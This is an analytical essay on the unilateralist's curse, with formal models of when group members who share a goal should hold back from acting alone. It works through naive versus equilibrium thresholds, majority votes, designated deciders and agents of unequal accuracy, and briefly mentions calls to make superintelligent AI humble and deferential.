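# Whether the caution urged by the unilateralist's curse applies to all rational agents with shared goals, whatever their capability

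## The unilateralist's curse and the claim about capability

The unilateralist's curse is a problem in the theory of group decisions that arises when several agents want the same thing and any one of them can take an action that affects them all. If each acts on its own estimate of the action's value, the action goes ahead whenever the most optimistic agent favours it, which is more often than it should. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, set out the problem formally and recommended that agents in this position become less willing to act alone.

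Their opening example is a group of scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publication could help others prepare defences, but it could also give somebody the means to build a devastating weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. This can happen even if nobody is selfish, because the member who most favours publication can act without the others' agreement.

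Suppose, though, that the dissenter is by far the best virologist in the group. The usual advice to defer to the others still applies to her. The question is whether every rational agent who shares the group's goals should follow this advice, or whether a sufficiently capable one may go ahead.

### The model

Bostrom and colleagues call the scientists' predicament a unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can bring about or block an outcome for everyone, whatever the others do. Their model has N agents, each able to take the action alone. The action has a true value V*, which is positive if the action serves the common good and negative if it harms it. The agents don't know V*, but each has an estimate equal to V* plus a random error. The errors are drawn independently from the same distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. An agent acts if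 and only if its estimate is above zero. Such an agent is called naive because it never considers what the others' conduct might imply about the action.

Take an action that is in fact harmful, so that V* is negative and everyone ought to hold back. An agent goes wrong only if its error is larger than −V*, enough to lift the estimate above zero. It avoids this with probability F(−V*). Since the errors are independent, all N agents avoid it with probability F(−V*)^N, and the chance that at least one of them wrongly acts is

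1 − F(−V*)^N.

With V* = −1 and normally distributed errors, the formula gives the following chances of a wrongful action. The middle column uses the paper's assumption about the size of the errors, and the right-hand column assumes errors half as large.

| Agents able to act | Errors with standard deviation 1 | Errors with standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 4.5% |
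| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% |

The chance is slightly below 50% with four agents and first exceeds 50% with five, although Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% at four. The discrepancy does not affect the argument.

Better judgment by every agent reduces the problem a good deal but does not remove it. With errors halved, it takes 31 agents rather than five to make a wrongful action more likely than not. In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the chance of a wrongful action approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, unless errors have a maximum size too small ever to make the action look good. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on groups that campaign for AI systems which might deserve moral concern, includes a similar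 calculation. Ten organisations that each judge a tricky intervention correctly 90% of the time have about a 35% chance of all getting it right. If they cut their error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance rises to about 74%.

If the action is good, with V* = +1, the group misses it only if every member mistakenly judges it bad. For five agents with errors of standard deviation 1, the chance of that is about one in ten thousand, compared with 15.9% for a lone agent. But the group is more than three times as likely as a lone agent to take a bad action of the same size, with V* = −1. If good and bad actions of this size are equally common, a single naive agent gains 0.34 per decision on average, while a group of five gains only 0.21, even though the other four agents are well-meaning and as competent as the first.

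Each agent's estimate in the model is unbiased, meaning that it is as likely to be too low as too high. The average estimate tends to settle near the truth as the group grows, which is the insight behind Condorcet's jury theorem on the reliability of large groups. But the highest estimate decides whether the action happens, and the larger the group, the further that estimate lies above the truth. The effect also depends on the agents' errors being independent. If all the agents made the same error, they would act as one, and the chance of a wrongful action would stay at 15.9% however many there were.

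The unilateralist's curse has a counterpart in auctions, the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item's value, and so is likely to have paid too much. The bidders each want a bargain for themselves, whereas the agents in a unilateralist situation are all trying to promote the common good.

### When any one agent can block

The same arithmetic also applies in reverse, when an outcome needs everyone's cooperation and any single agent can prevent it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, and he stays in the underworld. Modern cases include a treaty that every signatory must ratify and the veto that each permanent member holds in the United Nations Security Council, though some vetoes plainly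 reflect national interest rather than a different estimate of the common good.

For a good action with V* = +1 and errors of standard deviation 1, the chance that at least one of four agents wrongly blocks it is 49.9%, and with five agents it is 57.8%. These figures are the same as the earlier ones for V* = -1. The most pessimistic member now decides, so good actions fail too often.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, concludes that agents who could each start a project should lower their estimates of its benefit, and agents who could each block one should raise theirs. A committee member with a veto who takes the curse seriously will therefore use the veto less. The argument supports caution in the sense of reluctance to settle a matter alone. This kind of reluctance and reluctance to act coincide only when one agent can act without the others.

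### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy. In a unilateralist situation, each agent acting out of concern for the common good should reduce its likelihood of acting or blocking alone to the level that, judged in advance, is expected to remove the curse. They count a policy as successful if, were everyone to follow it, the group would be expected to act neither too often nor too rarely. Total abstention would fail this test because the group would forgo every good action along with the bad ones.

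"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes three ways to comply with its principle. The most direct is for the agents to share their data and reasoning before anyone decides, in the hope that they will then agree. This is often impractical because communication takes time, the agents may not know who the others are, and sometimes disclosure is the very action in dispute. The scientists with the airborne virus can confer among themselves, but consulting a rival laboratory that might have found the same thing would reveal the finding. Even people who have heard all the same facts and arguments often still disagree.

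An agent can instead adjust its own estimate, perhaps without talking to anyone. It asks how valuable the action would be, supposing that its own estimate is the highest in the group and everyone else has decided against acting, because its choice settles the outcome only in that case. A scientist inclined to publish would reason that her choice matters only if all her colleagues have considered publishing and declined, so she would lower her estimate. How much she lowers it depends on how many colleagues she has and how good their judgment is. The next section derives the resulting action threshold, which is how favourable an agent's evidence must be before it acts. Bostrom and colleagues accept that ideally rational agents could do all this, but they doubt that people usually can, because human reasoning only approximates the ideal and real values seldom come as precise numbers.

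Because of that doubt, they describe another way of complying, which is to obey a group norm. An agent may keep its own opinion and still leave the decision to a law, a majority vote or one designated member of the group. They summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought". This way of complying requires the least inferential ability and the most willingness to stand aside while believing that the group is wrong.

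Bostrom and colleagues claim only a presumption in favour of the principle, and they grant that history does not clearly support it. They say that the best way to comply depends partly on how sophisticated the agents are, but they do not say whether capability also affects how much an agent should hold back.

### What "capable" and "shared goals" mean

A capable agent might be one that judges well, reasons well or can get things done, and each of these abilities matters at a different point in the argument.

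An agent's accuracy is how close its estimates of an action's value tend to be to the truth, which the model represents by the spread of the errors. Since every agent draws its error from the same distribution, no agent in the model is more or less accurate than the rest. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, a technical addendum to the original paper, also treats agents as identical. The table above therefore shows what happens when everyone becomes more accurate together, but not what one unusually accurate member of a mediocre group should do. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that members of real groups vary in reliability, and that this variation does harm in two ways, because error-prone members take bad actions more often and are also likely to carry actions out less well. The 2016 model doesn't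 include the second effect, because it gives an action the same value whoever performs it.

Reasoning ability is how well an agent draws inferences from its own evidence and from what others do. It doesn't always go with accuracy. A brilliant virologist may have excellent evidence about a pathogen but never ask why none of her colleagues has published, while a mediocre one may think that question through perfectly. The model's result depends on its agents being naive. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts the mathematics of the 2016 paper but objects to informal descriptions of the result as a trap that agents of any kind must fall into. A rational agent that shares the group's aim considers when its choice would be decisive. If all the agents do this, wrongful action no longer becomes inevitable as the group grows, though mistakes remain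 possible.

An agent counts among the N only if it has the power to act, meaning that it can carry out the action alone. If a colleague has no means of publishing, their failure to publish is no evidence about whether publication is wise. But Bostrom and colleagues note that some agents lack the power because they judged the action harmful long ago and never developed the means, so counting only those who can act now would leave out these sceptics. Power also varies in degree, and more of it can call for more caution. Armstrong argues that a large technology company, which can release an innovation to a great many people at once, should be warier of its own first judgment than a small firm whose products regulators can more easily withdraw.

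The argument depends on a strict definition of "shared goals". Agents share goals if they all assign the same value to each outcome, so that they differ only in information or judgment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) shows why wanting the same sort of thing is not enough, using the example of two agents who both want a prize. If only one of them can have it, their aims are symmetric but opposed. They have a common interest only if they are on one team and win or lose together, because then their preferences over outcomes are identical.

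Ranking outcomes in the same order is not enough either. Suppose two of the scientists agree that publication is sure to bring better defences and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an attack. One thinks the attack would be 100 times as bad as the defences are good, so the expected harm is a tenth of the benefit and she favours publishing. The other thinks it would be 10,000 times as bad, so the expected harm is ten times the benefit and he is against publishing. They agree about every fact and about the order of the outcomes, so his refusal gives her no reason to think that she has misjudged the risk.

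In the game-theoretic version of their argument, Bostrom and colleagues (2013) make the strict assumption that all the agents have the same utility function. Elsewhere in the paper they leave open what the common good is, and allow that it might depend on how wellbeing is distributed as well as on the total. So two agents who both sincerely serve the common good may not share goals in the sense the argument requires.

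### Two readings of the claim

With these terms fixed, the claim that the caution applies whatever an agent's capability can mean either of two things.

On the weak reading, every rational agent in a unilateralist situation must allow for the fact that its choice matters only when the others hold back. If somebody else has already acted, the outcome is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent should weigh its options assuming that nobody has. This reasoning doesn't depend on how accurate the agent is. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* endorses the rule but suggests that it may need qualifying where several agents' actions make a difference only in combination and one agent's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. The weak reading also assumes reasoning ability, since an agent that ignored when its choice was decisive would not be fully rational, so capability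 can vary only in accuracy and in power to act.

The strong reading holds that every agent should defer to the group to about the same degree, however good or bad its judgment. Schwitzgebel (2026) comes near to this view in *Humble Superintelligence*, an essay on AI systems far more intelligent than people, though he does not say that all agents should defer equally. He wants designers to make such systems humble, cautious and unwilling to act alone, and compares them to a professor who knows far more about Kant than any undergraduate but still allows that a student may be right about a point of interpretation. Like Bostrom and colleagues, he worries about a world in which one dissenter can impose an outcome that 99% of people think worse. His case does not depend on shared goals, because the others whose approval he wants a system to seek include AI systems with different goals.

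The two readings give different advice to the best virologist in the laboratory. Suppose that she has studied the virus for years, while her four colleagues have only skimmed the data. Under the weak reading, she must consider what their reluctance implies about the risk. If it implies little, because they know little, she may slightly lower her estimate of the value of publishing and still publish. Under the strong reading, she should hold back about as firmly as they would in her place. The wording of the principle of conformity is compatible with both readings, because it specifies what universal adherence must achieve for the group but not how to divide the restraint among the members. As Bostrom and colleagues observe, a rule that the tallest member decides and everybody else abstains would satisfy the principle, even though the others would bear all the restraint.

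## Theory: why equally accurate agents with one goal should hold back

In a laboratory where every scientist judges equally well, reasons perfectly and wants the same outcome, each should still be reluctant to publish alone, however accurate they all are. The right amount of reluctance depends on what each expects the others to do, and even that amount can leave the group worse off than a simple vote would.

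### Supposing that nobody else has acted

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses a simpler model than the one with a numerical value V*. Publication is either good or bad, and the two are equally likely before anyone sees any evidence. Each of n scientists has a private signal, evidence the others lack, that is correct with probability p, and their errors are independent. The finding becomes public if at least one scientist writes the paper. Publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a beneficial one.

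Suppose that p is 75% and that one scientist's signal favours publication. On her own evidence, publication has a 75% chance of being good. She cannot see what her colleagues are doing. If somebody else writes the paper, the outcome is the same whatever she does, so she can ignore that case when deciding. Her choice affects the outcome only if nobody else writes it. She should therefore write only if publication is more likely good than bad given both her own signal and her colleagues' silence.

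What their silence implies depends on how they behave. A naive colleague would have written the paper on a favourable signal, so n − 1 silent naive colleagues mean n − 1 unfavourable signals. Her own signal cancels one of these and leaves n − 2 against publication. By Bayes' rule, the chance that publication is good is then

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2)).

With three scientists, this comes to 25%. With 15, the odds are about 1.6 million to one against publication. So in any group of three or more, a rational scientist who believes her colleagues are naive should stay silent whatever her own signal. Naive action is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

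A single scientist who holds back achieves very little. A naive group of 15 with signals that are 75% accurate makes the wrong decision 49.3% of the time. If one member works this out and holds back, the other 14 still make the wrong decision 49.1% of the time.

The reasoning comes from the study of juries. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) modelled juries in which one vote to acquit blocks a conviction, just as one paper ends the scientists' secrecy. A juror who privately thinks the defendant innocent can change the verdict only if all the others vote guilty, which suggests that she has missed something. She may therefore vote to convict against her own evidence, as many participants did in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). The 1998 paper also showed that requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common,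 and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people. By the same reasoning, a larger group of rational scientists may suppress more good papers.

### Why silence cannot be the answer either

If every scientist accepts this argument's apparent conclusion, nobody ever publishes. But then a colleague's silence reveals nothing, because he would have stayed silent whatever his evidence. A scientist with a favourable signal should therefore go back to putting the chance that publication is good at 75%, and publish. If all of them reason this way, however, they are naive again, and she should stay silent.

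The way out of the regress is for each scientist to publish on a favourable signal only some of the time. Let x be the probability that she does so, and suppose that nobody publishes on an unfavourable signal. When publication is good, a colleague stays silent with probability 1 − px. When it is bad, the colleague stays silent with probability 1 − (1 − p)x. A scientist will randomize only if publishing and staying silent look equally good to her when she is decisive, which requires

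p(1 − px)^(n − 1) = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)x)^(n − 1).

The left side is proportional to the chance that publication is good and that she sees a favourable signal while everyone else stays silent. The right side is the corresponding chance when publication is bad. With p = 75%, x is about 70% in a group of three, 43% in a group of five and 15% in a group of 15. At 15%, most colleagues with favourable signals also stay silent, so each silence is weak evidence against publishing, and the 14 silences together exactly offset her own signal.

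How cautious an agent should be therefore depends on how readily she believes the others will act. With the same evidence, a scientist should never publish if her colleagues are naive, should publish if they would never do so, and should publish about one time in seven if all 15 scientists follow the equilibrium.

The equilibrium also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* notes that naive action can be rational if the group is small, its signals are poor and missing a good paper is much worse than publishing a bad one. Suppose three scientists have signals that are 60% accurate, and missing a good paper is nine times as bad as publishing a bad one. A decisive scientist with a favourable signal should then assign a 40% chance to publication being good. She should publish, because publishing is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 10%. The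 same model also has other equilibria, in which the scientists follow different strategies from one another.

The scientists in this model cannot talk to one another, so the mixed equilibrium does not describe a group that can confer before anyone acts. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication and mistrials to jury models of this kind, and defends the unanimity rule against the charge that it produces more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals.

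### How high the threshold should be

Few people decide at random whether to publish. If their evidence comes in degrees, they don't need to, because they can act on strong signals and ignore weak ones. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, replaced the jury model's two possible signals with a full range and found a single symmetric equilibrium, meaning one in which all the jurors follow the same strategy. For the scientists, the counterpart of x is the action threshold, which is how strong a signal must be before they publish.

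Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for agents who all use the same one. They assumed that the action's true value, V*, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each agent's signal equals V* plus a normal error with the same standard deviation. A lone agent should act on any signal above zero. The best threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four.

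A lone agent with a signal of 1 would expect the action to be worth 0.5, because the error is as large as the usual variation in V* and so accounts for half the signal on average. In a group of four, the same signal only just justifies acting, because the agent's decision matters only if the other three all have signals below 1.

Bostrom and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest expected value for the group, and an agent that assumes its own choice is decisive would arrive at the same one. Raising the threshold slightly changes the outcome only if one agent's signal is right at the threshold and all the others are below it. If the action were worth more than zero on average in those cases, the group would gain by lowering the threshold, and if it were worth less, by raising it. At the best threshold the average is exactly zero, so an agent whose signal is at the threshold,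 and who assumes that nobody else has acted, is indifferent between acting and holding back.

A simple formula follows if the agents start with no idea of the action's value, so that every value of V* is equally plausible beforehand. (The derivation is the author's own.) Let the errors be normal with standard deviation σ, and write φ and Φ for the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The condition that a decisive agent at the threshold T is indifferent becomes

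∫ V φ((T − V)/σ) Φ((T − V)/σ)^(N − 1) dV = 0.

The φ term is the likelihood that the agent's own signal equals T, and the Φ term is the chance that the other N − 1 signals are lower. Now let u = (T − V)/σ, the agent's error in units of σ, so that V = T − σu:

∫ (T − σu) φ(u) Φ(u)^(N − 1) du = 0.

Apart from a factor of N, φ(u)Φ(u)^(N − 1) is the density of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The equation therefore holds when T equals σ times the expected value of that largest draw:

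T = σ × E[largest of N standard normal draws].

| Agents able to act | Threshold if errors have standard deviation 1 | Threshold if errors have standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |

The formula means that an agent should subtract 1.16 standard deviations from its signal and act only if the result is positive, because the most favourable of five signals overstates the truth by that much on average.

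Five scientists should apply the same rule whether they are brilliant or mediocre, with the threshold measured in standard deviations of their own error. If all five halve their errors, the threshold falls from 1.16 to 0.58, and they may publish on evidence that would not have been good enough before. But each still needs a signal 1.16 standard deviations above zero, because the standard deviation has halved too.

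The cancellation is exact only if the agents start with no idea of the action's value, but it nearly holds in other cases. With two agents and a normal distribution for V* centred on zero, the best threshold stays between 0.51 and 0.56 times the standard deviation of the errors, whatever their size. The 0.54 that Bostrom and colleagues report lies within this range.

Better judgment makes the rule matter less often. If the five scientists' errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, their threshold would be 0.12, and their estimates of a paper with a true value of 1 would exceed it almost every time. The rule would change their decision only for papers whose value was close to zero, where a mistake would matter little.

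### When a norm beats private caution

So far each agent has decided alone. A group norm, such as the rule that the tallest member decides, can help even perfect reasoners, as well as people who cannot work out for themselves how cautious to be. The member who decides under such a rule is the designated decider.

In this example, the 15 scientists each have a signal that is 75% accurate, the prior chance that publication is good is 50%, and mistakes in either direction are equally bad. The author calculated the error rates below from the model's formulas.

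| How the group decides | Publishes when it should not | Fails to publish when it should | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member acts naively | 98.7% | almost 0% | 49% |
| Every member follows the symmetric equilibrium | 42.6% | 17.7% | 30% |
| A designated decider | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

In the symmetric equilibrium, perfect reasoning reduces the error from 49% to 30%, but any one of these scientists deciding alone would be wrong only 25% of the time. No other strategy that all 15 could follow without communicating would bring the error below 30%. The scientists cannot learn by reasoning what information the others hold. A favourable signal is only three times as likely when publication is good as when it is bad, and a member can share it only by publishing, which makes the decision for the whole group. As the group grows, the equilibrium error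 settles at about 31%.

Greater accuracy doesn't change how these approaches rank. If all 15 agents had signals that were 95% accurate, the group would err about 27% of the time if each agent acted naively, 9% in the symmetric equilibrium, 5% with a designated decider, and less than once in a million decisions with a majority vote. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent would still publish on only about a fifth of its favourable signals.

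The advantage of a designated decider over private caution is less secure, because it depends on the signals being simple yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose five agents have graded signals with errors of standard deviation 1, and the action is worth either +1 or −1 with equal probability. By the same kind of calculation, the group errs 29% of the time if its members are naive, 16% with a designated decider, and under 7% if each member uses the best threshold. The threshold does better because a member with very strong evidence can act on it, whereas a designated decider ignores what the other four know. Bostrom and colleagues likewise found that the tallest-decides rule does slightly worse than the best threshold for five agents. A majority vote still does best, erring about 3% of the time.

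Condorcet's jury theorem explains the advantage of majority voting. If each member of a group is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of error approaches zero as the group grows. Votes should count equally when all members are equally accurate, but a group whose members differ in accuracy would do better to give the more accurate members' votes more weight.

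The theorem assumes that people vote according to their own evidence, but strategic agents might not. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) showed that such sincere voting need not be rational even when all the voters want the same thing. It is rational in the 15-scientist example, because one scientist's vote settles the result only if the other 14 split evenly, and an even split gives her no evidence about whether publication is good. She should therefore go by her own signal. If publication required 12 votes, her vote would be decisive only if 11 of the others were in favour, so some scientists with unfavourable signals would have reason to vote for publication.

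A vote also gives the losers a reason to agree with the result. Suppose the scientists vote eight to seven against publishing. Each of the seven now knows of eight unfavourable signals and seven favourable ones, and should think publication 75% likely to be bad, so none of them has to go along with a decision they still think is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues cite a more general theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann, that rational agents cannot disagree if they begin with the same probabilities and their current opinions and rationality are common knowledge. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the theorem applies to many real disputes, in which people start from different assumptions.

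A designated decider's choice gives the others much less information. If the tallest scientist stays silent, a colleague with a favourable signal knows of one signal for publication and one against. The odds are even, so she expects neither to gain nor to lose by breaking the norm. But if all 14 break it for this reason, the group is exactly as error-prone as if everyone had been naive.

When a real vote is impossible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent imagine one and act only if it judges that a majority would be in favour. This does not restrain agents who know only their own signals. A scientist with a favourable signal thinks it 75% likely that publication is good, and therefore about 75% likely that most of her colleagues have favourable signals too, so she publishes, as does every other scientist with a favourable signal. An imagined vote can restrain an agent only if it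 knows enough about the others' opinions to tell that it is unusually optimistic.

It is also unclear who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone competent to judge, or everyone affected, rather than only those able to act. They also consider excluding a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result. The jury theorem helps with only some of these choices. A competent outsider's independent evidence makes the majority more reliable whether or not the outsider could act. So does the defiant country's evidence, so excluding that country has to be justified by fairness or by the incentive that exclusion gives others to comply.

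### Why the best plan is also an equilibrium

Agents who share a goal have no reason to break the norm that is best for the group, whereas agreements among rivals often give each member a reason to do so. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, used the fact that in a common-interest game, where every outcome is worth the same to all the players, the combination of strategies with the highest expected payoff is a Nash equilibrium. If one player could do better by changing strategy alone, the change would raise everyone's payoff, so the original combination would not have been the best.

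McLennan used this to defend the jury theorem against the objection that rational people may not vote sincerely. If sincere voting would serve the group well, the best available strategies serve it at least as well, and those strategies are an equilibrium. Strategic reasoning therefore need not leave the group worse off, provided its members arrive at the best equilibrium.

That best equilibrium may require different members to do different things, which is hard to arrange if they cannot communicate. In 2012, Armstrong proved a related theorem for agents who cannot divide up roles. His agents have the same preferences, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and cannot communicate, so he assumes that they all adopt the same strategy, which may involve chance. He showed that if no small change made by everyone together would improve this strategy, no change of any size made by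 one agent alone would either.

In the proof, the agents are identical, so a slight shift in the probabilities of one of the 15 has the same effect on the group's expected payoff, to a first approximation, as a shift one-fifteenth as large by all of them. If the agents already use the best strategy they could all share, the small shift by everyone cannot raise the payoff, so the slight shift by one agent cannot either. A larger shift by one agent cannot help either, because the chance that nobody acts is the product of each agent's chance of not acting, which makes the expected payoff linear in any one agent's probabilities.

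For the 15 scientists, this means that publishing on about 15% of favourable signals is the best rule they can all follow, and nobody gains by breaking it. But Armstrong adds that an equilibrium involving chance is weak. If the other 14 kept to the rule, one scientist could publish on every favourable signal and the group would do no worse on average. If all 15 did so, their error would rise from 30% to 49%. So even if a scientist is right that her own lapse is harmless, she may be wrong to conclude that the rule doesn't matter.

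Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) extended the result to a much wider class of games in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. They note that the basic fact about best joint strategies has been known since the 1970s, from the economics of teams. In one of their examples, two identical self-driving taxis must each choose between a group of passengers going home and a group going to work. The taxis earn 2 if they split up and 1 if they make the same choice. If neither can tell which should go where, the best they can do is choose at random, for an average of 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, although assigning each taxi a different group would earn 2 every time.

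Emmons and colleagues also proved that, in a broad class of common-payoff games, a shared strategy involving chance can always be improved if several agents change in different ways at once. In the laboratory example, once one scientist starts to publish on every favourable signal, her silence becomes stronger evidence of bad news, and the other 14 do better never to publish. She becomes the designated decider, and the group's error falls from 30% to 25%. In games with random payoffs, Emmons and colleagues found that between 36% and 60% of the best shared strategies they could identify involved chance and could be improved in this way.

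Their theorem also covers agents of different abilities, if they all adopt one plan before learning which part each will play. The plan can assign different actions to accurate and inaccurate members. Agents can therefore follow the same rule without holding back to the same degree, so a symmetric rule doesn't support the strong reading, on which everyone should defer about equally.

### Settling on the same norm

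The scientists still have to expect the same norm. Suppose some think the tallest member should decide and others think the oldest should. If the tallest defers to the oldest and the oldest defers to the tallest, nobody decides, and the group misses every good paper. If both think the decision is theirs, the average error stays at 25%, but the group publishes 44% of harmful papers instead of 25%. The scientists can't settle on a norm just by knowing that the best plan is an equilibrium, because several plans are equilibria and each is worth following only if the other scientists follow it.

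*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) discusses the problem in its simplest form, a game called Hi-Lo. Two players choose High or Low without communicating. Each receives 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Almost everyone chooses High, but standard game theory cannot explain why they should, because both players choosing Low is also an equilibrium. High is the better choice only for a player who expects the other to choose it, and the other player's choice depends on the same kind of expectation.

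Gold and Colman reject the argument that a player with no idea what the other will do should choose High because the other's two choices are equally likely, which makes High worth 1 on average and Low a half. If this argument were sound, the other player would follow it too and would certainly choose High, so the two choices would not be equally likely.

Their own answer is team reasoning. A team reasoner asks what the group should do and then does her part, whereas an individual reasoner asks what she should do given what she expects the others to do. In Hi-Lo the pair does best if both choose High, so each team reasoner chooses High. Caring more about the other player would make no difference, because the payoffs are already identical. Shared goals are therefore not enough to bring two agents to the better equilibrium. They also have to regard the pair as a single agent, and in the basic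 theory each must know that the other does too, know that the other knows it, and so on.

Team reasoning recommends a vote if the scientists can hold one, because no other procedure in the example has nearly as low an error. It is less helpful for choosing a designated decider, because it selects a plan only if that plan is better than all the others, and 15 equally accurate scientists are equally good candidates. Height is a useful way to choose among them because people can see it and most groups have only one tallest member. Gold and Colman doubt that any argument can show that rationality alone requires people to think of themselves as a team, and they think moral reasons are more promising. A scientist who asks only what she herself should do makes no logical error, even if her colleagues would all be better off with a team reasoner in her place.

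In practice, agents often already have a norm to follow when they disagree. Armstrong argues in his 2016 response that institutions built for other purposes already restrain much unilateral action, so individuals may not need to be perfectly rational. His example is a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. In the model's terms, passing it on doesn't settle the outcome, so the researcher doesn't need the caution that a decisive agent should show.

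Bostrom and colleagues advise agents to defer to existing laws and customs wherever doing so would remove the curse, but they point out that national law may only move the problem from scientists to governments. If each country's scientists obey their own government, the most permissive government decides for everyone. Choosing who decides by seniority or height is harmless only if the group's members judge equally well. If the group knows that one member is by far the best virologist, it has more reason to choose by expertise than by seniority or height.

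## Theory: what changes when some agents judge better than others

Suppose only two people can publish the finding, the laboratory's best virologist and a mediocre colleague. Each should publish only if doing so would be worthwhile on the assumption that the other has stayed silent. Under this rule, the virologist may need to be no more cautious than if she were alone, while her colleague may need to stay silent in almost every case.

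### Two judges of unequal accuracy

Bostrom and colleagues calculated thresholds only for agents who judge equally well. This report extends their model to two agents who don't, and the derivation and numbers below are its own. As before, the action's true value V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The virologist's signal X₁ equals V plus a normal error with standard deviation s₁, and her colleague's signal X₂ equals V plus an independent normal error with standard deviation s₂. She publishes if X₁ exceeds her threshold T₁, and he publishes if X₂ exceeds his threshold T₂.

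Her choice matters only if he stays silent. On that assumption, a signal exactly at her threshold should leave her indifferent, and the same is true of him:

E[V | X₁ = T₁, X₂ < T₂] = 0

E[V | X₂ = T₂, X₁ < T₁] = 0

To solve the first condition, start with what she would believe from her own signal alone. A signal of T₁ gives V an expected value of m₁ = T₁/(1 + s₁²) and leaves a variance of v₁ = s₁²/(1 + s₁²). She would then expect his signal to be normally distributed around m₁ with variance v₁ + s₂². His silence tells her that his signal was below T₂, which lowers her estimate. The two effects cancel when

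m₁ = (v₁/√(v₁ + s₂²)) × φ(z₁)/Φ(z₁), where z₁ = (T₂ − m₁)/√(v₁ + s₂²).

His condition is the same with the subscripts swapped. For any pair of standard deviations, the two equations have exactly one solution, which is also the pair of thresholds that gives the group the highest expected value.

| Standard deviation of her errors | Standard deviation of his errors | Her threshold | His threshold | How often she acts | How often he acts |
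|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 35% | 35% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 1.67 | 45% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.73 | 49% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.00 | 7.35 | 50% | 0.05% |

In the last row, she behaves almost exactly as she would if only she could publish, while he publishes about once in 2,000 decisions. His threshold is high because the silence of such a good judge is strong evidence against publishing. His poor accuracy alone would not raise it, because a lone agent in this model should act on any signal above zero, however noisy. A signal of 7.35 would by itself lead him to expect the action to be worth 1.47, more than about 93% of all actions are worth, but her silence is enough to cancel that expectation.

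The right amount of caution therefore depends on an agent's accuracy relative to the others. A scientist whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 should use a threshold of 1.73 if her colleague's errors are half as large, 0.54 if they are the same size, and 0.18 if they are 1.5 times as large. The threshold changes even though her own evidence is equally good in all three cases.

Adding more of the weaker colleagues makes little difference if they follow the same reasoning. With four colleagues whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, the expert's threshold stays very close to zero, because all four would almost certainly have been silent anyway. If the four are naive and would each publish on any favourable signal, their silence is more informative and her threshold rises to about 0.40. She would still publish a paper with a true value of 1 about 88% of the time.

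### What equal restraint would cost

On the strong reading of the claim, everyone should defer to about the same degree. That policy does badly in this model. The next table gives the average gain per decision under four ways of deciding. For comparison, someone who always knew the true value would gain 0.399 on average.

| Standard deviations of the two agents' errors | Both naive | Better judge decides alone | Best pair of thresholds | Decision based on both signals |
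|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.308 | 0.326 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.252 | 0.282 | 0.290 | 0.307 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.319 | 0.357 | 0.358 | 0.364 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 0.268 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.359 |

If the agents in the last row had to use the same threshold, the best choice would be about 0.4, for an average gain of 0.282. If "the same degree" instead meant the same number of standard deviations of each agent's own error, they could gain 0.319. They would do better than under either rule if the weaker judge never acted and the expert followed her own signal.

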